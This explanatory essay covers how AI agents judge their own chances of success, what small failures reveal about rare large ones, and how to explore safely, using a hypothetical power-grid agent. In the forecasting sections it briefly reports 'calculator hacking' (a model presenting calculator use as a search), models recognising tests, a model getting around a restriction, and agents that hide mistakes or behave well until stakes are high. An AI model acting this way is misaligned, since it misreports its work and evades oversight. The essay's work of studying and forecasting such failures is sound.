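All three models were slightly more overconfident on the harder set. By Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's ratio, they score between about 0.8 and 0.9, far above the untrained people's 0.37. The comparison is rough because the models faced two separate sets of tasks, while the people had easy and hard questions mixed together. If a company had measured a model's overconfidence on the easier set and subtracted it from the model's estimates on the harder set, the corrected estimates would have been only two or three points too high on average. This is fairly good evidence that a correction can carry over to moderately harder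 tasks of the same kind.

Models' self-estimates look less reliable on individual tasks. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models that took a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest problems, but their difficulty ratings for the rest were barely related to their success. Adding a misleading detail hurt performance most on problems the model had rated easy.

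Training a model to state accurate probabilities doesn't necessarily remove the hard-easy effect either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that, even after such training, were underconfident on an easier set of maths problems and overconfident on harder ones. Adding a training stage beforehand reduced the expected calibration error on one of the harder sets from 23 points to 12. Calibration training can carry over to new subjects, since training on maths problems with the method in *CALIBER* (2026) also improved calibration on science and trivia questions. The method's developers caution that calibration on unfamiliar material remains difficult.

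### Whether failure improves later choices

Barkan and colleagues also used their one-dollar coding contracts to test whether models learn from their mistakes. Each model saw nine contracts in a row and could look back at how the earlier ones had turned out. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly everything and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and its profits rose. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, which is the share it could fulfil.

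Sonnet hadn't become any better at telling which contracts it could fulfil. It already had some ability to do so, but this was useless while it accepted them all. Suppose a model accepts the half of the contracts that look most promising and completes 60% of them. It makes an average of 10 cents per offer, whereas it would break even by accepting every contract. All the models chose sensibly given their own estimates of success, but even after repeated failures, no model's average estimate fell to the true figure of 50%.

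A model can learn more about its own limits if its developers train it on the results of its attempts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model in a text-based household simulation, where it completed about a fifth of its tasks. At every step, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and the training rewarded it for a good Brier score. Its expected calibration error fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12.

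Much of that improvement came from the model learning that it usually failed. Its average stated chance of success fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and a model that gave the same low number every time would also have looked well calibrated. But training also made its confidence better at separating successful attempts from failed ones. Before training, 49% of the early steps it was most confident about belonged to successful attempts, and afterwards between 56% and 66% did. The model had learned to recognise from the start which tasks it was likely to fail. In the household game it didn't get better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed, though in a second text game it did to some extent.

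An agent's average success rate is the part of its self-knowledge least likely to carry over to other problems. If a grid agent learns from street faults that it nearly always succeeds, that success rate may not hold for harder faults.

### Acting on an explicit estimate

An agent also has to use what it knows about its chances, and it may do so better if someone states them. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) first tests this on a simple version of Weitzman's search problem, in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can guess at once or check boxes first, but each check shrinks the prize. If a check leaves 60% of the prize, an agent that is 80% sure of one box should guess immediately, because guessing is worth 80% of the full prize on average, while checking first is worth at most 60%.

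The researchers' rule is to guess the most likely box if its probability is higher than the fraction of the prize that remains after a check, and otherwise to check that box. This rule isn't always best. If the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, and a check leaves 60% of the prize, guessing at once is worth 0.50 and following the rule is worth 0.48. A small model followed the rule in 23% of games without the boxes' probabilities and in 94% with them. When it didn't reason step by step, it followed the rule only 20% of the time, even with the probabilities.

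The jump from 23% to 94% exaggerates the benefit of stating an estimate, since a model without the probabilities could not work them out. The other two experiments are fairer tests. In one, the model could answer a factual question from memory or look it up first, which reduced the reward. It answered 23% of the questions correctly from memory and 58% after looking them up. If looking something up halves the reward, doing so earns an average of 29% of the full reward, so the model should answer from memory only when it has at least a 29% chance of being right. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 80% when it is actually 20% will answer from memory far too often.

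The model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 62 points. Ding and colleagues used other questions from the same collection to measure how often the model was right at each stated level of confidence. Replacing the stated levels with these measured rates reduced the error to 3 points. When they gave the model the corrected figure, it looked things up more when the penalty for doing so was small and less when it was large. Its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293.

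In the third experiment, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. The file's name gave a clue, and the model could either test its guess first or run its program right away. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to test first every time, however large the penalty for testing. A model that was also given the probability of each format sometimes skipped the test when the penalty for running the program was small. Its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the model trained without the probabilities.

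Explicit estimates made the agents explore more sensibly, although the gain in reward was small in both of the more realistic settings. But Ding and colleagues corrected the estimates using examples of the same kind as the test. If the corrected estimates are wrong on harder problems, an agent that relies on them will use them just as readily.

### Practising near the limit

Suppose the grid agent succeeds in 90% of its street jobs and, on average, estimates its chance of success in them at 90%. In a blackout, its true chance of success is 50%. With the earlier payoffs of 100 for a successful restart and −200 for a failed one, the agent should go ahead only if its chance of success is above two-thirds.

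If the agent's confidence is as insensitive to difficulty as an untrained person's, with a ratio of 0.37, it will fall by about 15 points when the agent's true chance of success falls by 40. The agent will estimate its chance at 75% and go ahead, expecting to gain 25 but losing 50 on average. With the experts' ratio of 0.60, it would estimate 66% and narrowly decide to hand over. With a ratio of 0.85, it would estimate 56% and hand over with little doubt.

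All three agents would have identical records on the street. Checking more street jobs won't show the company how quickly an agent's confidence falls as the work gets harder, so the practice has to include several levels of difficulty, some near the agent's limit. An agent that completes 99% of its jobs will fail only about twice in 200, which is too few failures to learn what they have in common. If it fails half of 200 simulated blackouts, there are a hundred failures to compare with a hundred successes.

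In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a system that used only hard examples to decide when to answer refused nearly all the easy ones. When it used only easy examples, it refused all the hard ones, although the researchers say this was partly due to how they defined "hard". They conclude that the examples have to include the difficulty the system will face.

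The agent should estimate its chance of success before each job and learn the true result soon afterwards. Weather forecasters, who have years of practice at estimating probabilities and soon find out whether it rained, are among the best-calibrated people psychologists have studied. If an engineer quietly corrects the agent's switching error and records a success, the agent will learn to be confident about jobs it gets wrong. If a switching error damages a transformer that fails a month later, the company has to correct the earlier record. Several attempts at the same simulated blackout would also help the agent learn to notice when an attempt is going badly, which Hathidara's model mostly failed to learn.

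The company can then leave some harder simulations out of the practice and ask the agent how likely it is to succeed at each one before it tries. If the agent predicts a 75% chance of success but succeeds only half the time, the company shouldn't let it decide on its own whether to restart the region.

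## Do small failures show where rare large ones will come from?

If the grid agent can't judge its own chances in a blackout, the company could try to estimate them from the agent's record on the street. A clean record proves less than most people expect, and one with failures may be more useful, but only if the same causes could also make a regional restart fail.

### What a clean record proves

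If each job independently has the same chance p of failing, the chance that the agent completes n jobs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n jobs without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they hear of operations without complications. If a surgeon has performed 100 operations of one kind and no patient has died, the true death rate could still plausibly be 3%.

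To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a company needs about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the company needs about 4.7 million in total. More modest claims need far fewer trials. After 59 clean simulated blackouts, the grid company could be fairly confident that its agent would fail in fewer than 5% of such blackouts. Eight clean blackouts would be enough to show that the failure rate is below a third, the break-even point in the earlier example. The rule is a serious obstacle only when people can't tolerate even a very rare failure.

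Aircraft software has to meet that kind of standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during ten hours of use. On average, it would run for ten billion hours before failing, which is over a million years with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

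Fixing bugs as they appear makes a program more reliable, but Butler and Finelli showed that it isn't enough to meet the required standard. In one program, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous level. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones cause fewer failures and removing each of them helps less. For one military-style command system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run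 without failures would give much confidence that it hadn't.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a program will keep running without failure, as judged by someone who started with no opinion about its reliability. If the program has already run for a time T without failing, its chance of lasting a further time t is T/(T + t). After 1,000 street jobs without a failure, the agent would have a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 without one, but only a 9% chance of completing another 10,000.

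People rarely start with no opinion, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that people should use whatever they already know, because a deliberately pessimistic estimate can lead to bad decisions later. This is good advice, but what they already know then needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours can expect it to last a million hours only if they already largely believed that before the test. That belief might rest on a long record with very similar programs, but nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

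Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubts about the test itself then limit how much confidence it can give. Suppose the grid agent completes three million simulated restarts without a failure. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something that would make the agent fail in one out of ten real blackouts, the company can't put the risk of failure in a real blackout below one in 1,000, however many more simulations it runs.

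### When a few losses make up most of the total

The company also needs to know how much its failures will cost. An average from small cases is a reasonable guide if all failures cost roughly the same, but a poor one if losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning a few very large losses make up much of the total.

Suppose the company's failures come in six sizes, from $10,000 to $1 billion. The smallest happens 100 times a year. Each larger size costs ten times as much as the one below it and happens a tenth as often, so the largest happens once in 1,000 years. Each size costs an average of $1 million a year, for a total of $6 million. But in nine years out of ten, the company will see none of the three largest sizes and will conclude that failures cost it about $3 million a year.

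The error is much worse if large failures are slightly more common. If failures of each size happen a fifth as often as those of the next size down, instead of a tenth, the three largest sizes account for 89% of the average cost. Watching more street jobs would improve only the company's estimate of the other 11%.

### The accident triangle

A company that sees few large failures could still predict them from its small ones if both have the same causes. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the large ones in proportion.

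Later research doesn't support a fixed ratio. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and found ten minor injuries for each serious one. The ratio also depends on the hazard, since a fall from a roof is much more likely to kill someone than a knife cut. Linda Bellamy's 2015 study of Dutch workplace accidents found that the ratio varied widely between hazards, but that small accidents could still help people understand large ones involving the same hazard.

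The triangle does have some value, however. In a 2018 study of more than 25,000 American mining sites, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore found that sites with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. This may be because badly run mines have more accidents of every kind. If so, minor injuries would help inspectors choose which mines to inspect, but preventing cut fingers wouldn't necessarily prevent explosions.

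Most small failures can have a different cause from most large ones. Suppose a factory has 100 minor injuries a year, 90 from slips and 10 from gas leaks. Slips cause one death for every 10,000 minor injuries, and leaks cause one for every 100. If the factory halves the number of slips, its minor injuries fall by 45%, but its expected deaths fall by only about 4%.

### Counting the wrong failures at Texas City

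Something similar happened at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, when workers restarting part of the plant overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Some of the liquid escaped and exploded. The explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Everyone who died was in or near trailers, some of them only 121 feet from equipment that, according to the Board, released flammable liquid and vapour straight into the air.

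BP's injury figures, which had looked good, measured *personal safety* (slips, falls and vehicle accidents), as the Board's chair explained in the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. They gave little information about *process safety*, which means keeping dangerous materials under control. The government's safety inspectors also concentrated on places with high injury rates. The Arizona Daily Star quoted the Board's conclusion that this had reduced their attention to rarer catastrophes. The inspectors had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998.

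The refinery had already had smaller failures of the relevant kind. Investigators documented eight serious releases of flammable material from the same venting system between 1994 and 2004, and found that the tower's liquid level had been abnormally high in most of its recent start-ups. But managers often failed to investigate incidents properly, and the refinery didn't encourage people to report bad news, according to findings quoted in *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019). So Texas City is strong evidence against using injury rates to predict explosions, but it also suggests that BP could have learned a lot from its earlier releases.

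### What a near miss is worth

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) says organisations can learn more from rare events in two ways. They can study one event in much greater detail, or simulate experience they haven't had, for instance by working out how a near miss could have ended. The aviation and nuclear industries do both. They investigate their few accidents very thoroughly and also look for warning signs among near accidents, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

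March and colleagues noticed that near misses are ambiguous. When a pilot narrowly avoids another plane, this is evidence that planes come dangerously close, but also that pilots avoid collisions. Estimating how often danger arises separately from how often it is averted resolves the ambiguity. Suppose the grid company thinks its agent makes one dangerous switching error in 10,000 jobs and that an engineer catches nine out of ten of these errors, so one job in 100,000 does damage. The company then sees five dangerous errors in 1,000 jobs, all of which the engineer catches.

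The agent now seems to make such errors about 50 times as often as the company thought. The engineer's success is much less informative, because someone who catches 90% of errors will catch five in a row 59% of the time. The company should therefore raise its estimate of the risk to around one job in 2,000, even though nothing has been damaged.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because they tend to count near misses as successes. In their experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices.

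Small failures have preceded some disasters. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, describes many incidents at the Westray coal mine in Canada that could have killed people but ended as near misses or lost production, before an explosion killed 26 miners there in 1992. Cooke also mentions the nine seal failures that came before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. But such cases make small failures look more predictive than they are, because people look for warnings after a disaster and rarely count the mines that had similar incidents and never exploded. To judge how seriously to take a warning, a company needs to know how often similar incidents were followed by a disaster and how often they were not.

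A company can learn before anything goes wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) recommends studying ordinary operations, where slow changes may be visible before they lead to an incident. For example, the grid company might notice that its engineers now take ten seconds to approve the agent's plans, down from two minutes.

### Forecasting rare failures in AI models

AI developers can collect far more data on small failures than a refinery can, because they can give a model the same request thousands of times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. For each request, they measured the probability that the model would respond in a particular harmful way, even if it was tiny. They then used the ten riskiest requests in a small test to predict the risk of the worst request in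 a much larger set.

Their forecasts assume that if the worst request causes the failure with probability 10^−k, then k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests causes a failure one time in a million, so k is 6, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10,000, so k is 4. Since k has fallen by a third, it should fall by a third again to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests, and then to about 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then cause a failure about one time in 60, although a developer who tried each of the first 1,000 once would probably have seen no failures.

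Jones and colleagues tested this mainly with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate.

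The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest, underestimated it 72% of the time. This supports the point about heavy tails, because typical requests predicted extreme ones poorly.

The researchers checked forecasts for sets of requests up to about 1,000 times as large as the original test. They think the method would also work for billions of requests, but they haven't shown this. They assume that later requests will come from the same source as the tested ones, which wouldn't be true of attackers who change their approach when it fails. They had to decide in advance which failure to look for, so the method can help a developer predict when a known failure will appear, but not discover one that nobody has thought of.

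In Deployment Simulation, a program takes real conversations with an older model, removes the older model's last reply, and has a new, unreleased model write a replacement (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). Other AI models then check the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour and look for new kinds. After the release, OpenAI can compare its forecasts with what the new model does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

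The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, for example predicting 15 cases per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 10. The method was best at detecting large changes. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7.

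The results look weaker when compared with simply assuming that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it wasn't more accurate overall. It did better on the kinds whose rates changed a lot, where it was closer for 8 of 11. Developers most need a forecast when the new model differs from the last one.

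The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real product's, which should be possible to fix. Their best success also involved calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When they later simulated that release, their search for new misbehaviour found it. This is only one example, and a fairly common one, so it is limited evidence that the search would find others.

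The simulation also largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled almost everything from conventional tests as a test, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

| | Jones and colleagues | Deployment Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 to 1,000 requests, most designed to cause a particular failure | Hundreds of thousands of past conversations |
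| What it forecasts | How risky the worst request will be in a larger set | How often each known misbehaviour will happen, and whether there are new kinds |
| Limit | Tested on sets up to about 1,000 times as large | About one case in 200,000 messages |
| Assumption about future use | Requests come from the same source | Conversations resemble recent ones |

Neither limit is nearly low enough for catastrophic risks. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the limit is even higher. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 and could rule out only new kinds that happened more than about once in 35,000 replies. Even that result assumes their search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times.

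Some evidence suggests that past conversations needn't match future ones closely. When the researchers repeated the simulation with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, which involved much weaker models, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Their ChatGPT simulations also covered only one reply at a time, so they couldn't have shown a model getting around a restriction over many steps, as OpenAI's long-running model did.

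### When a minor failure is a good warning

A minor failure is most informative when it begins a sequence that could end in a major one. The company can then estimate how often major failures will happen without waiting for one. Suppose the grid agent gives a dangerous command in one job out of 100, an automatic lock blocks 99% of those commands, and an engineer catches 90% of the rest. If the lock and the engineer fail independently, one job in 100,000 will end in serious damage. Showing directly that the rate is this low would take about 300,000 jobs without serious damage. The company could instead estimate the agent's error rate from 3,000 jobs, which would include around 30 dangerous commands, and test the lock and the engineer separately on thousands of deliberate errors in a simulator.

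The estimate is badly wrong if the safeguards share a weakness. If the company's map is wrong in one job out of 1,000, and that error makes the agent, the lock and the engineer all fail, serious damage will happen at least 100 times as often as the company calculated. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if they had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every program. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't establish that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates required for aircraft.

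Small failures are also better warnings when danger increases gradually. Engineers can load a bridge part until it begins to bend and learn how close ordinary traffic comes to breaking it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails because of a particular combination of events rather than too much of one kind of stress. An agent that handles 1,000 ordinary alarms may therefore fail when two unusual ones arrive together.

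Finally, someone has to find out about the small failures. Managers who discourage bad news can prevent this, and so can an agent that hides its mistakes. An agent that behaves well until the stakes are high enough would produce no small failures to find.

The grid company can learn from street jobs about wrong maps and misread alarms, which could also ruin the restart of a region. To learn about power stations falling out of balance, which street jobs can't reveal, it needs records of other companies' blackouts and near-blackouts, and simulations based on them.

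## When practice can itself do irreversible harm

A failed street job could do more harm than the grid company has so far assumed. The agent might try a switching sequence that nobody has used before, and the surge might destroy a transformer that takes a year to replace. A learner has to try things it is unsure about, and some of them may do damage that nobody can repair.

### Why learning theory assumes that mistakes can be repaired

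Theorists often judge a learner by its *regret*, the total reward the best strategy would have earned minus the total the learner earned. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. A learner can meet that standard by trying everything and then sticking to what works, as long as no single mistake loses too much reward.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of this assumption. Some theorists periodically return the learner to its starting point. Others assume that the learner can always get from any situation to any other. Others compare the learner only with the best it could do from its current situation, so past disasters don't count.

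The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why theorists have to make some assumption. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads to Hell, a reward of 0 forever. The agent cannot tell which is which. Over 1,000 steps, a wrong guess loses it 999 in reward, compared with about 1 if it could go back and choose again. By the most lenient standard, an agent in Hell is performing perfectly, because nothing it could do there would be better.

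### The agent that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even the lenient standard is dangerous for an agent that tries to meet it. The agent in the paper receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and it could be in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. The paper also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that had found one would have no reason to try anything else.

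Suppose the agent has tried a certain switching sequence three times with poor results, and never tries it again although it keeps having the chance. Everything it has seen is consistent with an environment in which the fourth try would bring the maximum reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in any environment a computer could simulate, even one as far-fetched as this, so it must make the fourth try. If that fails, the same reasoning applies to the fifth. The agent therefore has to keep repeating forever every course of action that a computer could specify, in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up.

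If one of those courses of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. With unlimited tries, its chance of survival falls to zero. The only other possibility is that the agent loses all access to anything that could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can't reach anything dangerous can't do much else. The proof applies to any event, so it covers the ruin of a grid as well as the destruction of an agent.

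The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents that must do well in every possible environment, including absurd ones. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, which was sensible but not how an asymptotically optimal agent would behave.

An agent that weighs probabilities can also stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent should then give up on it permanently, though it may be missing a large reward.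 A programme of practice likewise has to leave some things untried, and somebody has to decide which ones without trying them first.

### The price of caution

One way to choose is *bounded exploration*, in which the agent takes only actions that it can probably undo, or that probably lead to situations like those it has already seen. The agent may therefore never learn about anything outside those limits. It also has to know in advance what it can undo. The grid agent can close any switch it has opened, but closing the switch won't repair a transformer that was destroyed by opening it.

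A person can sometimes undo a mistake that a robot can't. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and needs a person to retrieve it. The paper's algorithm learns to recognise and avoid such states, and asks for help if the robot ends up in one. Practice then needs less supervision, but this doesn't help if the object breaks.

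Another approach is to assume the worst about anything unfamiliar. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its theories of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case expected result under those theories.

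Suppose the usual switching sequence always scores 50. A new sequence would score 60 under one theory (60% probable), 55 under a second (36%), and 0 under a third (4%), in which it destroys the transformer. An agent set to 95% considers only the first two theories, which together cover 96%. The new sequence's worst score under those two is 55, so the agent uses it. An agent set to 97% must also consider the third theory, which lowers the worst score to 0, so it stays with the usual sequence.

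Cohen and Hutter prove that, for a suitable set of theories, designers can choose a setting at which the agent will almost certainly never be the first to cause a given event, even if they can't describe the event. The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so such an agent is also unlikely to make an unprecedented improvement. Nobody could carry out the full calculation in a realistic environment, and an agent this pessimistic hardly explores at all.

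For that reason, their agent sometimes hands control to a *mentor*, who may be a person or a program that people already trust. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Mentee, also leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more by doing so. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the chance that it hands over control shrinks to zero.

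The researchers tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid world where about a fifth of the squares held traps that permanently penalised any agent that entered them. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. But the theory guarantees only that Mentee explores as safely as its mentor. When Mentee acts without the mentor, it can still generalise badly, with disastrous results.

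Cohen and colleagues also give a reason to have the mentor explore instead of just vetoing the agent's plans. A person may never take a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions by accident, yet fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it. For example, an engineer might approve the agent's strange switching plan even though they would never have thought of it themselves.

### How far a mentor's advice carries

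An agent that asks for help only occasionally has to apply the answers to situations the mentor never saw. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when this is safe. At each step, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these chances.

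Learning is much harder when mistakes can be catastrophic, because the chances of surviving each mistake multiply. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps, an error rate of only 1%. If each mistake has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has a 0.6% chance of avoiding one. A low average risk per step isn't enough, because the total risk over all steps has to go to zero.

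Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, there are problems on which it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Suppose the possible situations fall into a huge number of small groups, and the right action in one group reveals nothing about the right action in another. An agent that asks too rarely will never have asked about most of the groups, so it has to guess when it encounters them.

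They get a positive result by assuming that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn the mentor's way of acting. The agent mostly follows such an algorithm, but it asks for help when the current situation is too different from every situation in which the mentor has recommended the action the agent is about to take. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and asking for help limits how dangerous each one can be. As the number of steps grows, the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks to zero, and so does the extra risk of catastrophe from using the agent instead of the mentor.

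Both results use an assumption that they call *local generalization*. Write μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. The assumption is that, for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If L is 0.01 and two situations are 0.5 apart, using the advice from one in the other adds at most half a percentage point to the risk. Advice can become less reliable as the situations get further apart, but it can't suddenly become disastrous.

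The assumption is reasonable if "distance" measures the right thing. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues use the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a good measure of distance would have to put those two spots far apart. The agent has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which no existing method can do, although it doesn't need to understand why they differ. Two blackouts might look identical on every instrument except one, and that difference could determine whether restarting a power station is safe.

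The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, with no resets. But the number of questions can grow almost as fast as the number of steps. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, an agent that takes a million steps might have to ask on 3% of them when n is 1, and on 53% when n is 10. The result shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't offer a practical way to train a grid agent.

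Early experiments suggest that recognising unfamiliar situations is the weak point. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. Language models did better in a different test, in which 12 of them worked through 144 simulated tasks. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. The mention of safety alone might explain the improvement, because the researchers didn't test instructions that mentioned safety without offering the option to quit.

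There may also be no suitable mentor. For a restart that happens once in decades, the company's engineers may be almost as inexperienced as the agent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that if nobody can do a high-stakes job with near-perfect safety, it may be better not to use AI for it.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. Their agent starts with familiar cases, where it knows that acting is rewarded, and works outwards. Suppose acting in a familiar case gives a reward of 10, and the reward can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance from that case. The agent can't lose anything within 5 units and can lose at most 2 within 6, so it can risk acting there to find out what happens. It abstains from anything much further away. This is close to a mathematical version of practising on minor tasks first, but it requires that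 doing nothing is safe, which isn't true during a blackout.

None of these guarantees covers an agent that learns caution from its own minor failures. The 2025 paper mentions someone who becomes more careful after serious but non-fatal food poisoning, but leaves this kind of learning for future work.

### When society is the learner

Societies face the same problem with a new technology, since they may learn that it is harmful only after they depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can each switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back.

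In their model, each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is disastrous. Suppose people start with a 20% probability that it is, and that a disastrous technology has about a 10% chance of causing the disaster each year. After ten years without one, the probability falls to about 8%, and after twenty to about 3%. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do least damage and speeding up once people are fairly sure it is safe. Private companies will move too fast if they don't bear all the damage.

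If the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster progress also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions and often reaches the opposite conclusion. They assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology. Gans assumes that people can learn about it only through use, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice any harm.

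Suppose a government can use a technology over two periods. Using it everywhere brings a benefit of 10 per period, but there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 30 per period. The expected value of using it for one period is 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5, so a government that could never learn more would reject it.

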